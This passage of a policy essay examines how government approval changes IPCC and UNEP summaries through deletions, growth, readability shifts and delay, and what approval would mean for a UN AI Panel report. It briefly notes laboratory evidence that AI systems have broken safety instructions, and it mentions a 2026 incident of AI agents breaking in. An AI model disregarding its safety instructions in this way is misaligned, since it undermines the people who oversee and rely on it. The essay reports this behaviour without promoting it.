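China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the passage. Delegates also criticised a figure for focusing on carbon dioxide and ignoring other gases. According to reports from the meeting, delegates approved the carbon budget last of all the parts of the summary. Talks ran into the early hours of the final day, and with a press conference approaching, the objectors gave way in return for some additions.

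In the previous section's model, the references probably raised the strongest wording that the reluctant governments would accept, because rejecting a sentence backed by that much research would have looked unreasonable. The deadline also helped, and the authors were unusually committed. Several had spent years trying to change how governments set climate targets. Authors with less at stake might have dropped the passage when they heard the rumours. Lahn's account relies partly on interviews with the scientists who won the argument, and they may remember their preparations as more decisive than they were.

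A year later, the same authors prepared a table of carbon budgets for the Synthesis Report, and some developing countries wanted it to include a limit of 1.5°C. Few published studies had examined that limit, so scientists derived the numbers from models designed for higher temperatures. The authors included these figures despite their weak basis because they feared that some of those countries would otherwise oppose the whole table. Delegates accepted the table without controversy, including a row comparing the budgets with the world's fossil fuel resources. The authors had documented one finding more thoroughly and published another on weaker evidence because they anticipated objections.

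### What an AI author might hold back

Authors preparing an AI report for government approval would probably be most confident about findings backed by several published studies, such as evidence that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests. Using that behaviour to estimate the chance of a catastrophe outside the laboratory would be harder to defend, because it involves judgement and there is no simple relationship to support it like the one behind the carbon budget. The authors might leave out a probability of catastrophe even if most of them privately agreed on a range.

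Some authors would also avoid wording that a particular government could take as criticism. The UN AI Panel's executive summary reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". An author who needed governments' approval might keep the percentages, which have a source, and replace the warning with a phrase like "governance challenges". The new phrase would be accurate, but a minister would learn much less from it.

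Comparing drafts with approved summaries cannot reveal this kind of change, because the authors have already removed the warning from the draft. The model from the previous section shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose the authors would give a finding a strength of 8 if they did not have to consider governments, the most reluctant government will accept 6, and the authors' own minimum is still 5.

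| Strength in the draft | Approved strength | Loss that a comparison finds | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the authors write what they think) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 (they predict the objection correctly) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (they expect more resistance than there is) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 (they exaggerate to leave room for bargaining) | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The worst outcome for readers is in the third row, where a comparison would show no loss. If authors became better at predicting objections over the years, approval would seem to do less damage even if the published findings stayed just as weak. Exaggerated drafts would make governments look more destructive than they were.

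Researchers can look for hidden caution in other ways, but none is very reliable. They can interview authors, but scientists may be more willing to describe resisting pressure than giving in to it. They can also compare old predictions with what happened, as Brysse and colleagues did, but this takes years and does not show whether the caution came from fear of governments or from ordinary scientific restraint.

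Such omissions would be easier to detect for AI because the UN AI Panel has already published findings without government approval. If governments later gained the right to approve its summaries, researchers could compare the new drafts with the 2026 report to see which subjects were described more vaguely or left out. They would have to allow for changes in the evidence and in the Panel's membership. The 2026 report may not be fully candid either, since its authors knew that the General Assembly could reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in 2027.

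## What comparisons of drafts and approved summaries have measured

Researchers can count the changes made to a draft summary, but not the findings that authors left out of it. Mach and colleagues compared the government review drafts of eight IPCC summaries with the texts that governments finally approved. Four of the summaries come from the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) and four from its fifth (2013 and 2014). Each assessment had one summary from each of its three working groups and one for its Synthesis Report.

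The comparison uses drafts from before the authors responded to governments' written comments, so for seven of the summaries it measures the combined effect of the authors' rewriting and the approval session. For the eighth, the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, Mach and colleagues also used the version from after the rewriting and before the session, so they could separate the two effects.

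### Growth and deletion

All eight summaries grew longer, by 17% to 53%. The average length, not counting figures and tables, rose from 5,572 words to 7,270 in the first round and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the second.

A summary can grow overall and still lose a lot of text, so Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted by the number added. A ratio of 0 means that nothing was deleted, and a ratio of 1 means that as many words were deleted as added. If a summary grows by a share *g* of its original length and the ratio is *F*, the deletions amount to roughly *gF*/(1 − *F*) of the draft. For the 2007 summary on impacts, that is 0.17 × 0.47 / 0.53, or about 15%.

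| Summary | Growth | Words deleted per word added | Approximate share of draft deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2007 | 25% | 0.07 | 2% |
| Impacts, 2007 | 17% | 0.47 | 15% |
| Limiting emissions, 2007 | 53% | 0.11 | 7% |
| Synthesis Report, 2007 | 31% | 0.17 | 6% |
| Physical science, 2013 | 20% | 0.13 | 3% |
| Impacts, 2014 | 25% | 0.12 | 3% |
| Limiting emissions, 2014 | 27% | 0.33 | 13% |
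| Synthesis Report, 2014 | 35% | 0.09 | 3% |

Only two summaries ended with fewer figures than their drafts, and both came from sessions that participants and observers described as especially tense. One of them, the 2014 summary on limiting emissions, still grew by 27%, more than the physical science summary of the year before, even though about an eighth of its draft was removed.

Whether the tension caused the deletions is less clear. Mach and colleagues suggest that it may have, but also that the authors may have rewritten these two drafts heavily before the session, which would have left delegates with unfamiliar text and in a bad mood. Both could be true, and without the intermediate drafts, the figures cannot show how much of the lost text the authors removed themselves.

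The amount of rewriting was probably larger than the table shows, because Mach and colleagues seem to have counted only the net change in each paragraph's length. A paragraph that lost 50 words and gained 60 would then count as 10 words added and none deleted.

They also measured nine passages that published accounts had identified as politically sensitive. Six of these got longer, some by a much larger proportion than the summaries they appeared in. In the 2013 summary, the findings on the supposed pause in global warming went from 54 words to 128, and the passage on cumulative emissions, which contained the carbon budget, went from 145 to 275. In 2014, after the press had covered a leaked draft, the findings on global economic damage went from 113 words to 259.

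Three passages got shorter. The one on fundamental changes to societies and economies lost only ten words. The section on international cooperation lost two thirds of its text, and delegates deleted the box on the climate convention. Governments had failed to agree on both. When delegates did resolve a disagreement, the passage usually got longer, presumably because they settled it by adding conditions, examples and context. Judging by these figures, the most serious simplification in the earlier model of the two vetoes seems to be that it leaves out the text delegates add.

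A single ratio is also a poor measure of whether a summary has lost an important passage. The box was only 156 words long, and the summary that lost it has the second-lowest ratio of the eight.

### Why authors and delegates changed the text

Mach and colleagues studied the 2014 summary on impacts more closely. They split the changes into the smallest practical units, counting two alterations to one sentence separately if they had different purposes, and assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Of the 886 revisions, the summary's authors had made 598 in the draft they prepared before the session, and the other 288 came from the session. The table shows the main purposes as a share of all those assigned at each stage.

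| Purpose | Authors, before the session | Plenary session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

The authors' revisions mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous, while revisions in the approval session focused more on policy relevance and additional examples. The session accounted for about a third of the revisions but 46% of the growth in length, so delegates tended to add text where authors had more often reworded it. Three long tables passed fairly quickly, perhaps because adding an example to a table is an easy way to satisfy a government.

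Mach and colleagues think authors respond more fully to governments when the two meet face to face and the authors need the governments' consent. They accept that a simpler explanation may be that governments raise more points about policy when they speak than when they write. They think the additions are generally useful to policymakers. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the same procedure, argues that governments sometimes make the reports less relevant to policy.

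The coding warrants some caution because Mach, Mastrandrea and Field were among the editors of the report whose summary they analysed, and Field had co-chaired the working group that produced it. Mach coded and checked the revisions, and Freeman, who was not an editor, questioned her decisions as a second coder. The editors' experience was valuable because the wording of a change rarely reveals why someone wanted it. But they were also judging a process they had helped to run and admired; Field called it "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*.

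The categories may make political changes look harmless. A coder could reasonably have filed India's 2023 request for a figure on pre-1990 emissions under comprehensiveness, balance or policy relevance, and none of these labels would show that the addition helped one side in a dispute.

The choice of summary matters too. Mach and colleagues picked the one they knew best, and the session that approved it was unusually constructive, according to *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues, 2016). Only about 3% of the draft was deleted. The purposes of the changes might have looked different for the 2014 summary on limiting emissions, which governments approved two weeks later in a much worse atmosphere.

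### Whether approval makes summaries harder to read

Barkemeyer and colleagues measured the readability of the same eight summaries with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). A higher score means an easier text, and ten extra words per sentence lower the score by about ten points. IPCC summaries from 1990 to 2014 scored 20 on average, compared with 50 for tabloid newspaper articles about them.

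According to this study, approval made five of the eight summaries harder to read and three easier. The five came from sessions that Barkemeyer and colleagues judged to be tense, based on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports, and the three came from sessions they judged to be cooperative. The largest fall in readability score was 5.3 points, for the 2014 summary on limiting emissions, roughly the effect of making every sentence five words longer. That summary ended with the lowest score of the thousand or so documents in the study. Across all eight summaries, however, the average scores before and after approval did not differ significantly.

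Mach and colleagues calculated the same score and found that four summaries became easier to read and four became harder. The two studies found the same direction of change for five summaries. Barkemeyer and colleagues found that the physical science summaries of 2007 and 2013 became harder to read, while Mach and colleagues found that they became easier. For the 2007 summary on limiting emissions, the findings were reversed.

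The disagreement seems to come mainly from how the researchers prepared the text. Statements in an IPCC summary end with references to the full report, such as "11.2, 11.3, Box TS.4", which software counts as words although readers skip them. Mach and colleagues removed these references and all text from figures and tables. They say that Barkemeyer and colleagues left the references in and included text from figures and tables in some versions but not others. If so, part of the apparent effect of approval came from differences in how the text was prepared, and the figures from Mach and colleagues are more reliable.

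With those figures, the link between tension and readability becomes much weaker. The mood of the session predicts the direction of change for only five of the eight summaries, which is little better than chance. Still, in both studies, the two summaries with the heaviest deletions became harder to read.

The studies also used different standards of comparison. Barkemeyer and colleagues compared the summaries with newspapers and with news and editorials in scientific journals, while Mach and colleagues used summaries of World Bank reports and the US National Climate Assessment, which professional editors had worked on. The IPCC's summaries look poor next to the journalism and fairly ordinary next to the other summaries. The second standard seems fairer for a document that has to state dozens of technical findings, though a minister with little time to read might prefer the first.

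Mach and colleagues added five measures because the Flesch score doesn't measure how sentences fit together. Seven of the eight summaries repeated and linked their main terms more consistently after approval. This can help non-expert readers even when it lengthens the sentences and lowers the Flesch score. But seven of the eight used more abstract language than the professionally edited summaries. Both teams recommended more help from professional editors or communicators.

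Neither team tested whether officials understood the text. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, Amelung, Fischer and colleagues (2016) accept that the summaries score badly but point out that the effect on understanding is unknown. One of them had been a lead author of an IPCC chapter, and they suspect that repeated rounds of review lead authors to choose vaguer statements over clear ones. That would reduce fidelity as well as readability, but their explanation is based on experience and they did not measure it.

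### Changes that counting cannot detect

A summary can be longer and easier to read but less faithful to the evidence. In 1995, scientists and delegates from major oil-exporting countries argued for two days over whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible". They settled on "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. "Appreciable" implies an effect large enough to matter, while "discernible" implies only one that scientists can detect, a difference that a word count would not measure.

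Of the purposes for revisions that Mach and colleagues coded, the degree of qualification is probably the closest to the strength of a claim. It made up only 5% of the total, which is some evidence that delegates and authors did not spend most of their effort adding caveats. But the percentages do not separate revisions that strengthened a claim from those that weakened it. A few dozen changes in qualification could also matter more than hundreds of clarifications if they affected the main findings.

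Automated comparison has the same problem. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, studied the 2022 summary on limiting emissions, on which more than 40 governments had sent 4,954 written comments. The text grew by 28%, from 17,359 words to 22,212, as its authors responded. Bayer and Crippa also measured the Levenshtein similarity of the two versions, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. It was 0.51, where 1 means identical, so the summary's authors had rewritten the draft extensively. A second measure, which compares vocabulary and gives less weight to common words, was 0.75.

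These scores detect rewriting well but are poor at detecting when a claim has been weakened. Replacing "appreciable" with "discernible" takes seven edits, so a sentence of 80 characters would still have a similarity of 0.91. Adding a long but harmless example would reduce the score much more.

### Later research

More recent studies have concentrated on what governments try to achieve. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, a follow-up study of the same 2022 summary, Crippa and Bayer (2026) checked whether the summary's authors had acted on 3,646 of the comments. The authors changed the text in response to 31% and deleted something in response to 8%. They were more likely to accept a government's comment if academics from its country had helped write the relevant chapters. Where British academics made up 12% of the author team, for example, a British comment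 was about nine percentage points more likely to be accepted.

Crippa and Bayer think IPCC authors favour comments from their own governments to help their careers, but the evidence for favouritism is mixed. When they showed 167 authors invented comments and randomly varied the country each was attributed to, the authors did not favour their own governments. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the authors had to decide alone and without the full report, which is not how they normally work.

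Crippa and Bayer treat the experts' draft as a reasonable approximation of the science and regard accepted comments as political influence. This is probably too harsh. In one accepted comment, the United States asked why solar power supplied a smaller share of electricity than wind when both had about the same capacity. The draft's authors added an explanation, which improved the summary. The draft is also an imperfect standard if its authors had already softened it to avoid objections. All of these changes came before the approval session, when the authors could still reject a comment without risking the removal of the whole sentence.

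Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* used records of the sessions and found that states try to influence how the IPCC describes the scientific consensus, in line with their positions in climate negotiations. This is evidence about the states' motives, but it does not measure how much the text changed between draft and approval.

Researchers have tried other methods on documents that governments do not approve line by line. *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence* describes a program that scored a World Health Organization guideline by how closely its vocabulary resembled submissions from the sugar industry or from public health groups. The score barely changed between the draft (0.25) and the final guideline (0.24), but the final version used the words "low" and "moderate" much more often because it included new notes on the weak quality of the evidence. A method designed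 to detect a change of position could therefore miss added qualifications. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) used a language model to measure how close each version of a climate report was to the final one. This can show when a text stops changing much, but not whether it has become more or less faithful to the evidence.

There seems to be no comparable study of IPBES summaries. IPBES authors do not redraft after governments comment, so comparing the draft with the approved summary would isolate the effect of the approval session, which the IPCC figures mostly cannot do.

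The existing numbers suggest that approval usually makes a summary longer, and that large cuts are concentrated in the sessions and passages where governments fail to agree. They do not show whether the surviving sentences are as strong as the originals. A summary of AI risks that went through the same process would probably grow too, and its length would be poor evidence of how a warning about loss of control had changed. To find out, researchers would have to check whether each draft finding's verb, stated confidence and prominence had changed. Apparently nobody has yet done this for an entire IPCC summary.

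## When approval fails or comes late

Governments eventually approved all eight summaries that Mach and colleagues compared. But in October 2025, delegates met in Nairobi to approve the summary of the seventh Global Environment Outlook and did not agree on a text. It was the first such failure in the series, according to AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025).

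### The meeting in Nairobi

Governments had seen the summary well before the meeting. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* lists two rounds of government comments on drafts, from November 2024 to January 2025 and from August to October 2025. Between the rounds, a drafting meeting took place on Jeju Island in South Korea. UNEP (2025) then set aside five days, from 27 to 31 October, for delegates to review and approve the summary.

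About 70 countries took part, according to *UN Report ‘Hijacked’ By US, Others On Fossil Fuels* (2025), a BBC article reprinted by Kapital FM. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to the minutes, which AFP saw. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. A Guardian article republished by Witness Radio also names Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina as objectors, and lists plastics and eating less meat among the disputed subjects.

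The United States did not attend the Nairobi negotiation in person. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the assessment and former chair of the IPCC, told the BBC that US officials joined by teleconference at the very end and said they could not agree with most of the report. The US could still withhold its consent after missing nearly all of the negotiation, whereas delegates who had to leave the IPCC's 2023 session to catch flights lost their say over the last passages.

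Press accounts describe what the objectors opposed more fully than their reasons. Some delegations apparently questioned whether the process was scientific, judging by a statement the United Kingdom made for 28 countries: "We witnessed diversion attempts to question the scientific nature of this process." The statement accepted that every state may protect its national interests but added that "science is not negotiable". Henri Rueff, a coordinating lead author, similarly complained to Allheilig in *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* that consensus lets a few delegations block progress through "procedural rather than evidential objections". Rueff and the 28 countries were on the losing side, so the objectors might describe their own arguments differently.

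Some objectors gave reasons in public six weeks later, at the UN Environment Assembly, which oversees UNEP, though they were mostly talking about the assembly's decisions as a whole. The United States rejected "bloated multilateralism" and "climate change theater" and opposed any new mandates for UNEP, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *OECPR-7 and UNEA-7* (2025). Iran maintained an earlier reservation about the Global Environment Outlook and stressed national considerations. Saudi Arabia called for transparent processes driven by member states. In the Bulletin's account, none of the three disputed a particular finding.

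They may still have had a better case than their critics allowed. Rueff explained in the same interview that earlier editions mainly documented environmental problems, whereas the seventh concentrates on solutions. It recommends a rapid move away from fossil fuels and large cuts in subsidies. A government could reasonably say that such recommendations tell countries what to do, which the IPCC's rules forbid its authors from doing. The UN AI Panel must also avoid prescribing policy, so a summary of its findings would presumably be less open to this objection. But a government could still object to a warning that seemed to imply a particular policy by calling it prescriptive, as Germany did with the words about abatement in 2023.

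In the earlier two-veto model, a sentence is cut when no wording satisfies both the authors and the most reluctant government, but the rest of the summary survives. In Nairobi the whole summary was lost. The BBC attributes this to the scientists' refusal to water down or change their findings. Dropping the passages on fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies would have left out much of what the report recommends. It is also doubtful that concessions would have worked. A government that rejects most of a report has no obvious wording to offer, and the United States spoke too late for anyone to look for it.

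### What UNEP published instead

UNEP launched the full report on 9 December with an executive summary and a set of key messages, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary* (2025) runs to more than 50 pages and carries a disclaimer that its views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of UNEP.

The authors kept at least some of the disputed material. The executive summary calls for governments to phase out and repurpose environmentally harmful subsidies, which it puts at about $1.5 trillion a year for energy, food and mining. It attributes rising resource consumption partly to increasingly resource-intensive lifestyles, "especially in high-income countries", and mentions vested interests among the powers that need reform. Delegates would probably have tried to qualify all of this in a line-by-line session.

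The chapters seem to be unchanged. None of the press accounts mentions a change to them, and UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, told AFP that the report's integrity was not in question. IPCC authors adjust the chapters to match the approved summary, but the authors in Nairobi had no approved summary to match. The failure to approve one therefore probably did little damage to the report's fidelity, and may have protected it.

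The report lost the governments' endorsement, and this soon had practical effects. At the December assembly, some delegations wanted the decision on the next assembly's agenda to mention the report, to highlight its importance to policymakers. Others objected to mentioning it because its summary lacked government approval, which a few governments had blocked in October. Delegates eventually deleted the reference.

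But the damage was limited. The ministers' declaration, which the assembly adopted by consensus, still welcomed the report's launch. Switzerland, speaking for 58 states, regretted that governments had challenged the science while the report was being prepared, and called for science free from political and financial interference. Approval would not have guaranteed a warmer reception. In 2018 the United States let an IPCC summary on 1.5°C of warming pass, but two months later it refused to "welcome" the report at the climate talks in Katowice. Scientific American covered the dispute in *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*.

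### Press coverage and use by governments

The failure itself became news. AFP and the BBC both opened with the dispute and described the findings further down. The Guardian opened with the estimate that unsustainable food and fossil fuel production causes $5 billion of environmental damage an hour. The Associated Press also led with the findings and left the American rejection until near the end (Webber, 2025, *UN says world must jointly tackle issues of climate change, pollution, biodiversity*). Even Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, printed the $5 billion figure and the finding that removing harmful subsidies could cut emissions by a third.

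A handful of articles isn't enough to tell whether coverage suffered. The dispute may have attracted editors who would have ignored another long report on the environment, but it also took up space they could have given to the findings. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare this coverage with coverage of the sixth edition, which had an approved summary.

The effect on governments is harder to judge after only a year. Rueff argues that findings without government endorsement lose the political legitimacy they need to drive collective action, and the BBC also thought the report's impact was weaker. Delegates at the December assembly worried that the findings would not reach policymakers without the summary. These concerns are plausible, but none of them shows that any policy would have been different. The 58 states that defended the report can use it anyway, and the governments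 that rejected it would probably have ignored an approved version. The loss may be greatest for countries in between, especially those with small environment ministries. They could have quoted an approved summary in negotiations without defending the science themselves.

UNEP could also publish without approval. The authors knew their work would appear even if the talks failed, which probably made it easier to refuse concessions. If the UN AI Panel could publish nothing until governments had agreed, its members would have to choose between a weaker summary and none. A government that wanted no report would then have little reason to negotiate. This is a practical concern because the United States voted against the Panel's appointment.

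### How long approval takes

Approval takes up only a small part of an environmental assessment's timetable. The IPCC reviews each report in several rounds. For example, experts had from October to December 2025 to comment on the first draft of its special report on cities. For a Synthesis Report, governments have eight weeks with the revised draft, and the approval session lasts about a week. Together, these add about nine weeks to a cycle of six or seven years.

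The proportions were similar for the seventh Global Environment Outlook. More than three years passed between its first meeting in September 2022 and its launch in December 2025. The last round of government comments and the approval meeting together took three months at most. The launch then had to wait another 39 days for the assembly.

Governments that have to review and approve a report can also argue about how long they need to do it. At a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, the IPCC failed for the fifth time in a row to agree when the three main reports of its current cycle should appear (Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026)). One group of countries wanted all three in 2028, in time for the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Another group, including China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wanted a longer timetable because developing countries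 need more time to review and approve the reports. Saudi Arabia proposed publishing them in 2028 and 2029, so some would miss the stocktake.

The argument about workload has some merit. Many countries send only one delegate to an approval session, and the same few officials may have to read thousands of pages from three working groups in quick succession. But several countries with very small administrations supported the earlier timetable, including Belize, Palau, Samoa and Vanuatu, and the Cook Islands said it left enough time for reviews.

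Saudi Arabia, China and Russia also played down the importance of the reports to the stocktake, while the Netherlands warned that late reports would be much less relevant to policy. Whatever each government's motives, a report that arrives after a decision can't influence it any more than one that omits the relevant finding. The authors can't veto a delay, because their authority depends on the evidence in the chapters, and that evidence has no bearing on when governments should meet. Comparing the draft with the approved summary wouldn't reveal this loss of influence either.

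### The September brief with approval added

The UN AI Panel works on a much shorter timetable. Its members wrote their entire July 2026 report in about the time that the Global Environment Outlook's last government review and approval meeting took. Their brief on that summer's break-in by AI agents came out on 21 September. A nine-week delay would be minor for the IPCC but large for a document like this.

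Suppose governments had needed to approve the brief, and the Panel had sent them the text for comment on 21 September instead of releasing it that day. After eight weeks for comments, the approval session could have opened on Monday 16 November. If delegates had agreed by Friday, the brief could have appeared on 23 November.

AI systems would have improved in the meantime. According to the Panel's July report, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Researchers measure this length by how long a task takes a skilled person. If the doubling time is *D* months, a delay of *d* months multiplies the length by 2 to the power *d*/*D*. Over nine weeks, the length would grow by 23% to 43%.

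The table compares this with a faster timetable and with two based on the Global Environment Outlook. It assumes, purely for illustration, that AI could complete ten-hour tasks on 21 September.

| Timetable | Publication date | Task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 21 September 2026 | 10 hours |
| Two weeks for comments and a one-week session | 12 October 2026 | 10.7 to 11.3 hours |
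| Eight weeks for comments and a one-week session | 23 November 2026 | 12.3 to 14.3 hours |
| Thirteen weeks for comments and approval, as in Nairobi | 21 December 2026 | 13.4 to 16.8 hours |
| The same, plus a 39-day wait for a launch event | 29 January 2027 | 15.3 to 21 hours |

The dates in the last two rows are based on the assumption that the August 2025 round of government comments began on August 1. If it began later that month, the dates would be up to four weeks later. All the rows with approval are also based on the assumption that delegates agree on time. Delegates at the 2023 IPCC session agreed late, and those at the Nairobi meeting did not agree at all.

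The two-week timetable would shift the burden to small delegations. An official who has two weeks to read a technical brief, consult other ministries and get instructions may not comment at all. Governments with large AI industries and specialist staff would be better prepared, and their objections would probably shape more of the text. The timetable also leaves no time to translate the brief so that governments have it in all six UN languages, as they do at IPBES.

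A dispute over dates like the one at the IPCC would do much more damage to an assessment of AI capabilities. If progress continued at the same rate, AI could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the end of a year's delay, and the assessment would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

This calculation is a rough guide to the effect of a delay. The length of the tasks a system can complete does not directly measure how dangerous it is, and the trend may speed up or slow down. An account of a break-in also remains true when newer systems appear, and its lessons may become more important as AI becomes more capable. A brief's statements about how well current systems perform, or how reliably developers can detect a problem, go out of date much sooner, so a delay in approval would affect them more.

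Missing the world leaders' gathering in New York might matter more than the change in capabilities. The Panel had timed its brief for that gathering, and by 23 November the leaders would have been home for weeks. To have an approved text ready by 21 September, the Panel would have had to send governments a complete draft by 20 July, less than three weeks after its preliminary report. That would have left little or no time to investigate an incident from the same summer.

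Waiting for approval might delay access to the findings less than the dates suggest. A draft that goes to nearly 200 governments can easily leak, as one did before the 2014 IPCC session on impacts, so journalists and officials might learn the main findings early. However, governments could dismiss the leaked text as unofficial and provisional. The extra weeks could also improve the brief, since government comments sometimes expose errors or gaps. Outside experts could provide much of this scrutiny without a right of approval, and probably in less time.

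Authors who expected a draft to wait nine weeks or more might also leave out figures that would soon be out of date and describe AI capabilities in more general terms. The summary would then be vaguer even if no government asked for changes.

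## Findings about catastrophic harm

Delay would affect every finding in an AI summary, but governments would probably object to only some. To predict what approval would do to one of those findings, one has to start from the wording the UN AI Panel published without approval, then find the most similar IPCC text and see what delegates did to it. Governments' own statements about AI also help, because a state that has signed a warning will find it harder to call the same warning unscientific. One can then use this evidence to write a sentence that might pass an approval session. Because the sentence is invented, the prediction should also specify what would prove it wrong. The same steps work for findings about loss of control and concentration of power.

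In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel already hedges the claim with "may" and gives no probability or date. The executive summary doesn't define "catastrophic". Its first example is that AI could help people with little expertise do harm in fields from biotechnology to fraud, and a delegate could reasonably ask whether fraud counts as a catastrophe. Governments would have less to weaken here than in a stronger claim, but the Panel would also find such a general claim harder to defend.

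The closest precedents are the IPCC's attempts to describe dangerous climate change. Article 2 of the UN climate convention sets the aim of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Scientists can estimate what a given amount of warming would do, but calling the result dangerous also takes a value judgement, as does calling an outcome of AI catastrophic.

### The burning embers diagram

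In 2001 the IPCC's summary on the impacts of climate change included a diagram that its creators nicknamed the burning embers. It had five columns, one for each "reason for concern": threatened ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. Each column turned from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose. For *The Colour of Risk*, Mahony and Hulme (2012) interviewed 11 of the scientists involved and learned that few studies existed at the time, so the diagram's creators used their own judgement to decide where the colours should change. They considered traffic-light colours but rejected green because it would have suggested that some warming was safe.

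The next assessment kept the five reasons for concern but left the diagram out of the chapter. Late in the process, some authors decided to update the diagram after all and presented the new version to the working group's approval session in Brussels in April 2007. Governments could then object that it did not appear in the full report. Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, said that "four fossil fuel dependent countries accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because they thought it involved too much judgement.

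Schneider did not name the four countries in his remark. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* quotes the journalist Andrew Revkin, who reported that the main opposition came from officials of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. He relied on what participants told him. The Associated Press watched the last three and a half hours of the session and reported, in Fox News' *Scientists*, that the same four countries used the deadline to bargain hard. This supports Revkin's list, but it concerns the session in general and does not show who opposed the diagram.

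Government objections were probably only one reason the IPCC excluded the diagram. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, a later history of the diagram, says the IPCC left it out after governments objected. Mahony and Hulme also mention the tight timetable and objections from senior members of the working group itself. Martin Parry, one of the group's co-chairs, told the Associated Press that some parts of the summary disappeared because delegates ran out of time to work on them.

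Governments accepted the conclusion behind the diagram in words, although some of them had refused the diagram itself. In November 2007, delegates met in Valencia to approve the summary of the Synthesis Report, and Belgium asked for a figure showing how the reasons for concern had changed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–17 November 2007* (2007), the authors said this would be difficult to produce, so delegates settled for an existing figure on risks to ecosystems. The approved text said that all five reasons for concern had become stronger since 2001, but a busy minister is much more likely to remember a diagram than the text. A group made up largely of the chapter's authors published the updated diagram in a journal in 2009, with the red starting at lower temperatures.

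An AI panel could have the same problem with a chart rating the severity of different risks. If the chart appeared only in the summary, a government could reject it on procedural grounds without disputing the evidence. A written warning about catastrophic outcomes would be harder to reject this way if the full report also contained it.

### Two boxes on dangerous climate change

The burning embers diagram returned in March 2014, when delegates in Yokohama approved a box on human interference with the climate system. Mach and colleagues found that the box grew from 445 words in the government review draft to 593 in the final summary. Delegates discussed the revised draft one sentence at a time, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–29 March 2014* (2014) describes their changes.

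Some of the changes made the warning less vivid. Canada asked to remove "drastic" from a phrase about "abrupt, drastic and irreversible" changes, and an author agreed that the word was redundant. The diagram had dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C of warming. Saint Lucia, supported by other island states and several other countries, wanted another at 1.5°C, while the United Kingdom suggested removing all the lines so that the diagram would look neutral. Delegates replaced the lines with ordinary marks at every half degree, so 2°C no longer stood out.

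The change most relevant to AI concerned damage to the world economy. The draft said that the overall risk to the economy and biodiversity was high at around 3°C of additional warming, but with only low confidence in the economic part. Saudi Arabia, Australia and the United States questioned the mixture of confidence levels. The approved version bases the high risk at 3°C on biodiversity loss alone. A separate statement says that economic damage accelerates as temperatures rise and that few studies have estimated it for 3°C or more. This is arguably a more accurate account of the evidence, but it no longer describes the economic risk as high.

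Delegates also strengthened the summary. At the IPCC chair's suggestion, they added a footnote to the box to explain that estimates of disaster losses are too low because it is hard to put a price on lives or cultural heritage. Elsewhere, the United Kingdom persuaded them to describe the possible effects of warming as "irreversible" instead of "challenging". But they deleted a sentence saying that, without adaptation, coastal flooding and loss of land would affect and displace hundreds of millions of people by 2100. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana had wanted the sentence to mention Africa, while Australia, Canada and the United States had doubted its accuracy.

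Seven months later in Copenhagen, delegates failed to agree on the other box, a 156-word passage on Article 2 in the draft summary of the Synthesis Report. An informal group met several times between Thursday and Saturday. Some delegations wanted more on adaptation and sustainable development, and others disagreed about whether to mention 1.5°C. The authors revised the box repeatedly and brought a new text to the plenary on Saturday afternoon, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014).

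Of the countries that resisted this text, only the United States had reportedly opposed the burning embers. Saudi Arabia, China, Bolivia and Venezuela wanted to accept the authors' version as it stood. The United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan had reservations about even using it as a basis for discussion. When the chair proposed deleting the box, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Peru and Saudi Arabia expressed regret but agreed. Delegates removed it from both the summary and the longer report.

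Timing probably explains part of the difference between the two outcomes. In Yokohama, delegates could send a disputed sentence to a small group and come back to it. In Copenhagen, they saw the final text of the box on the last afternoon, and the meeting closed at 4:40 pm.

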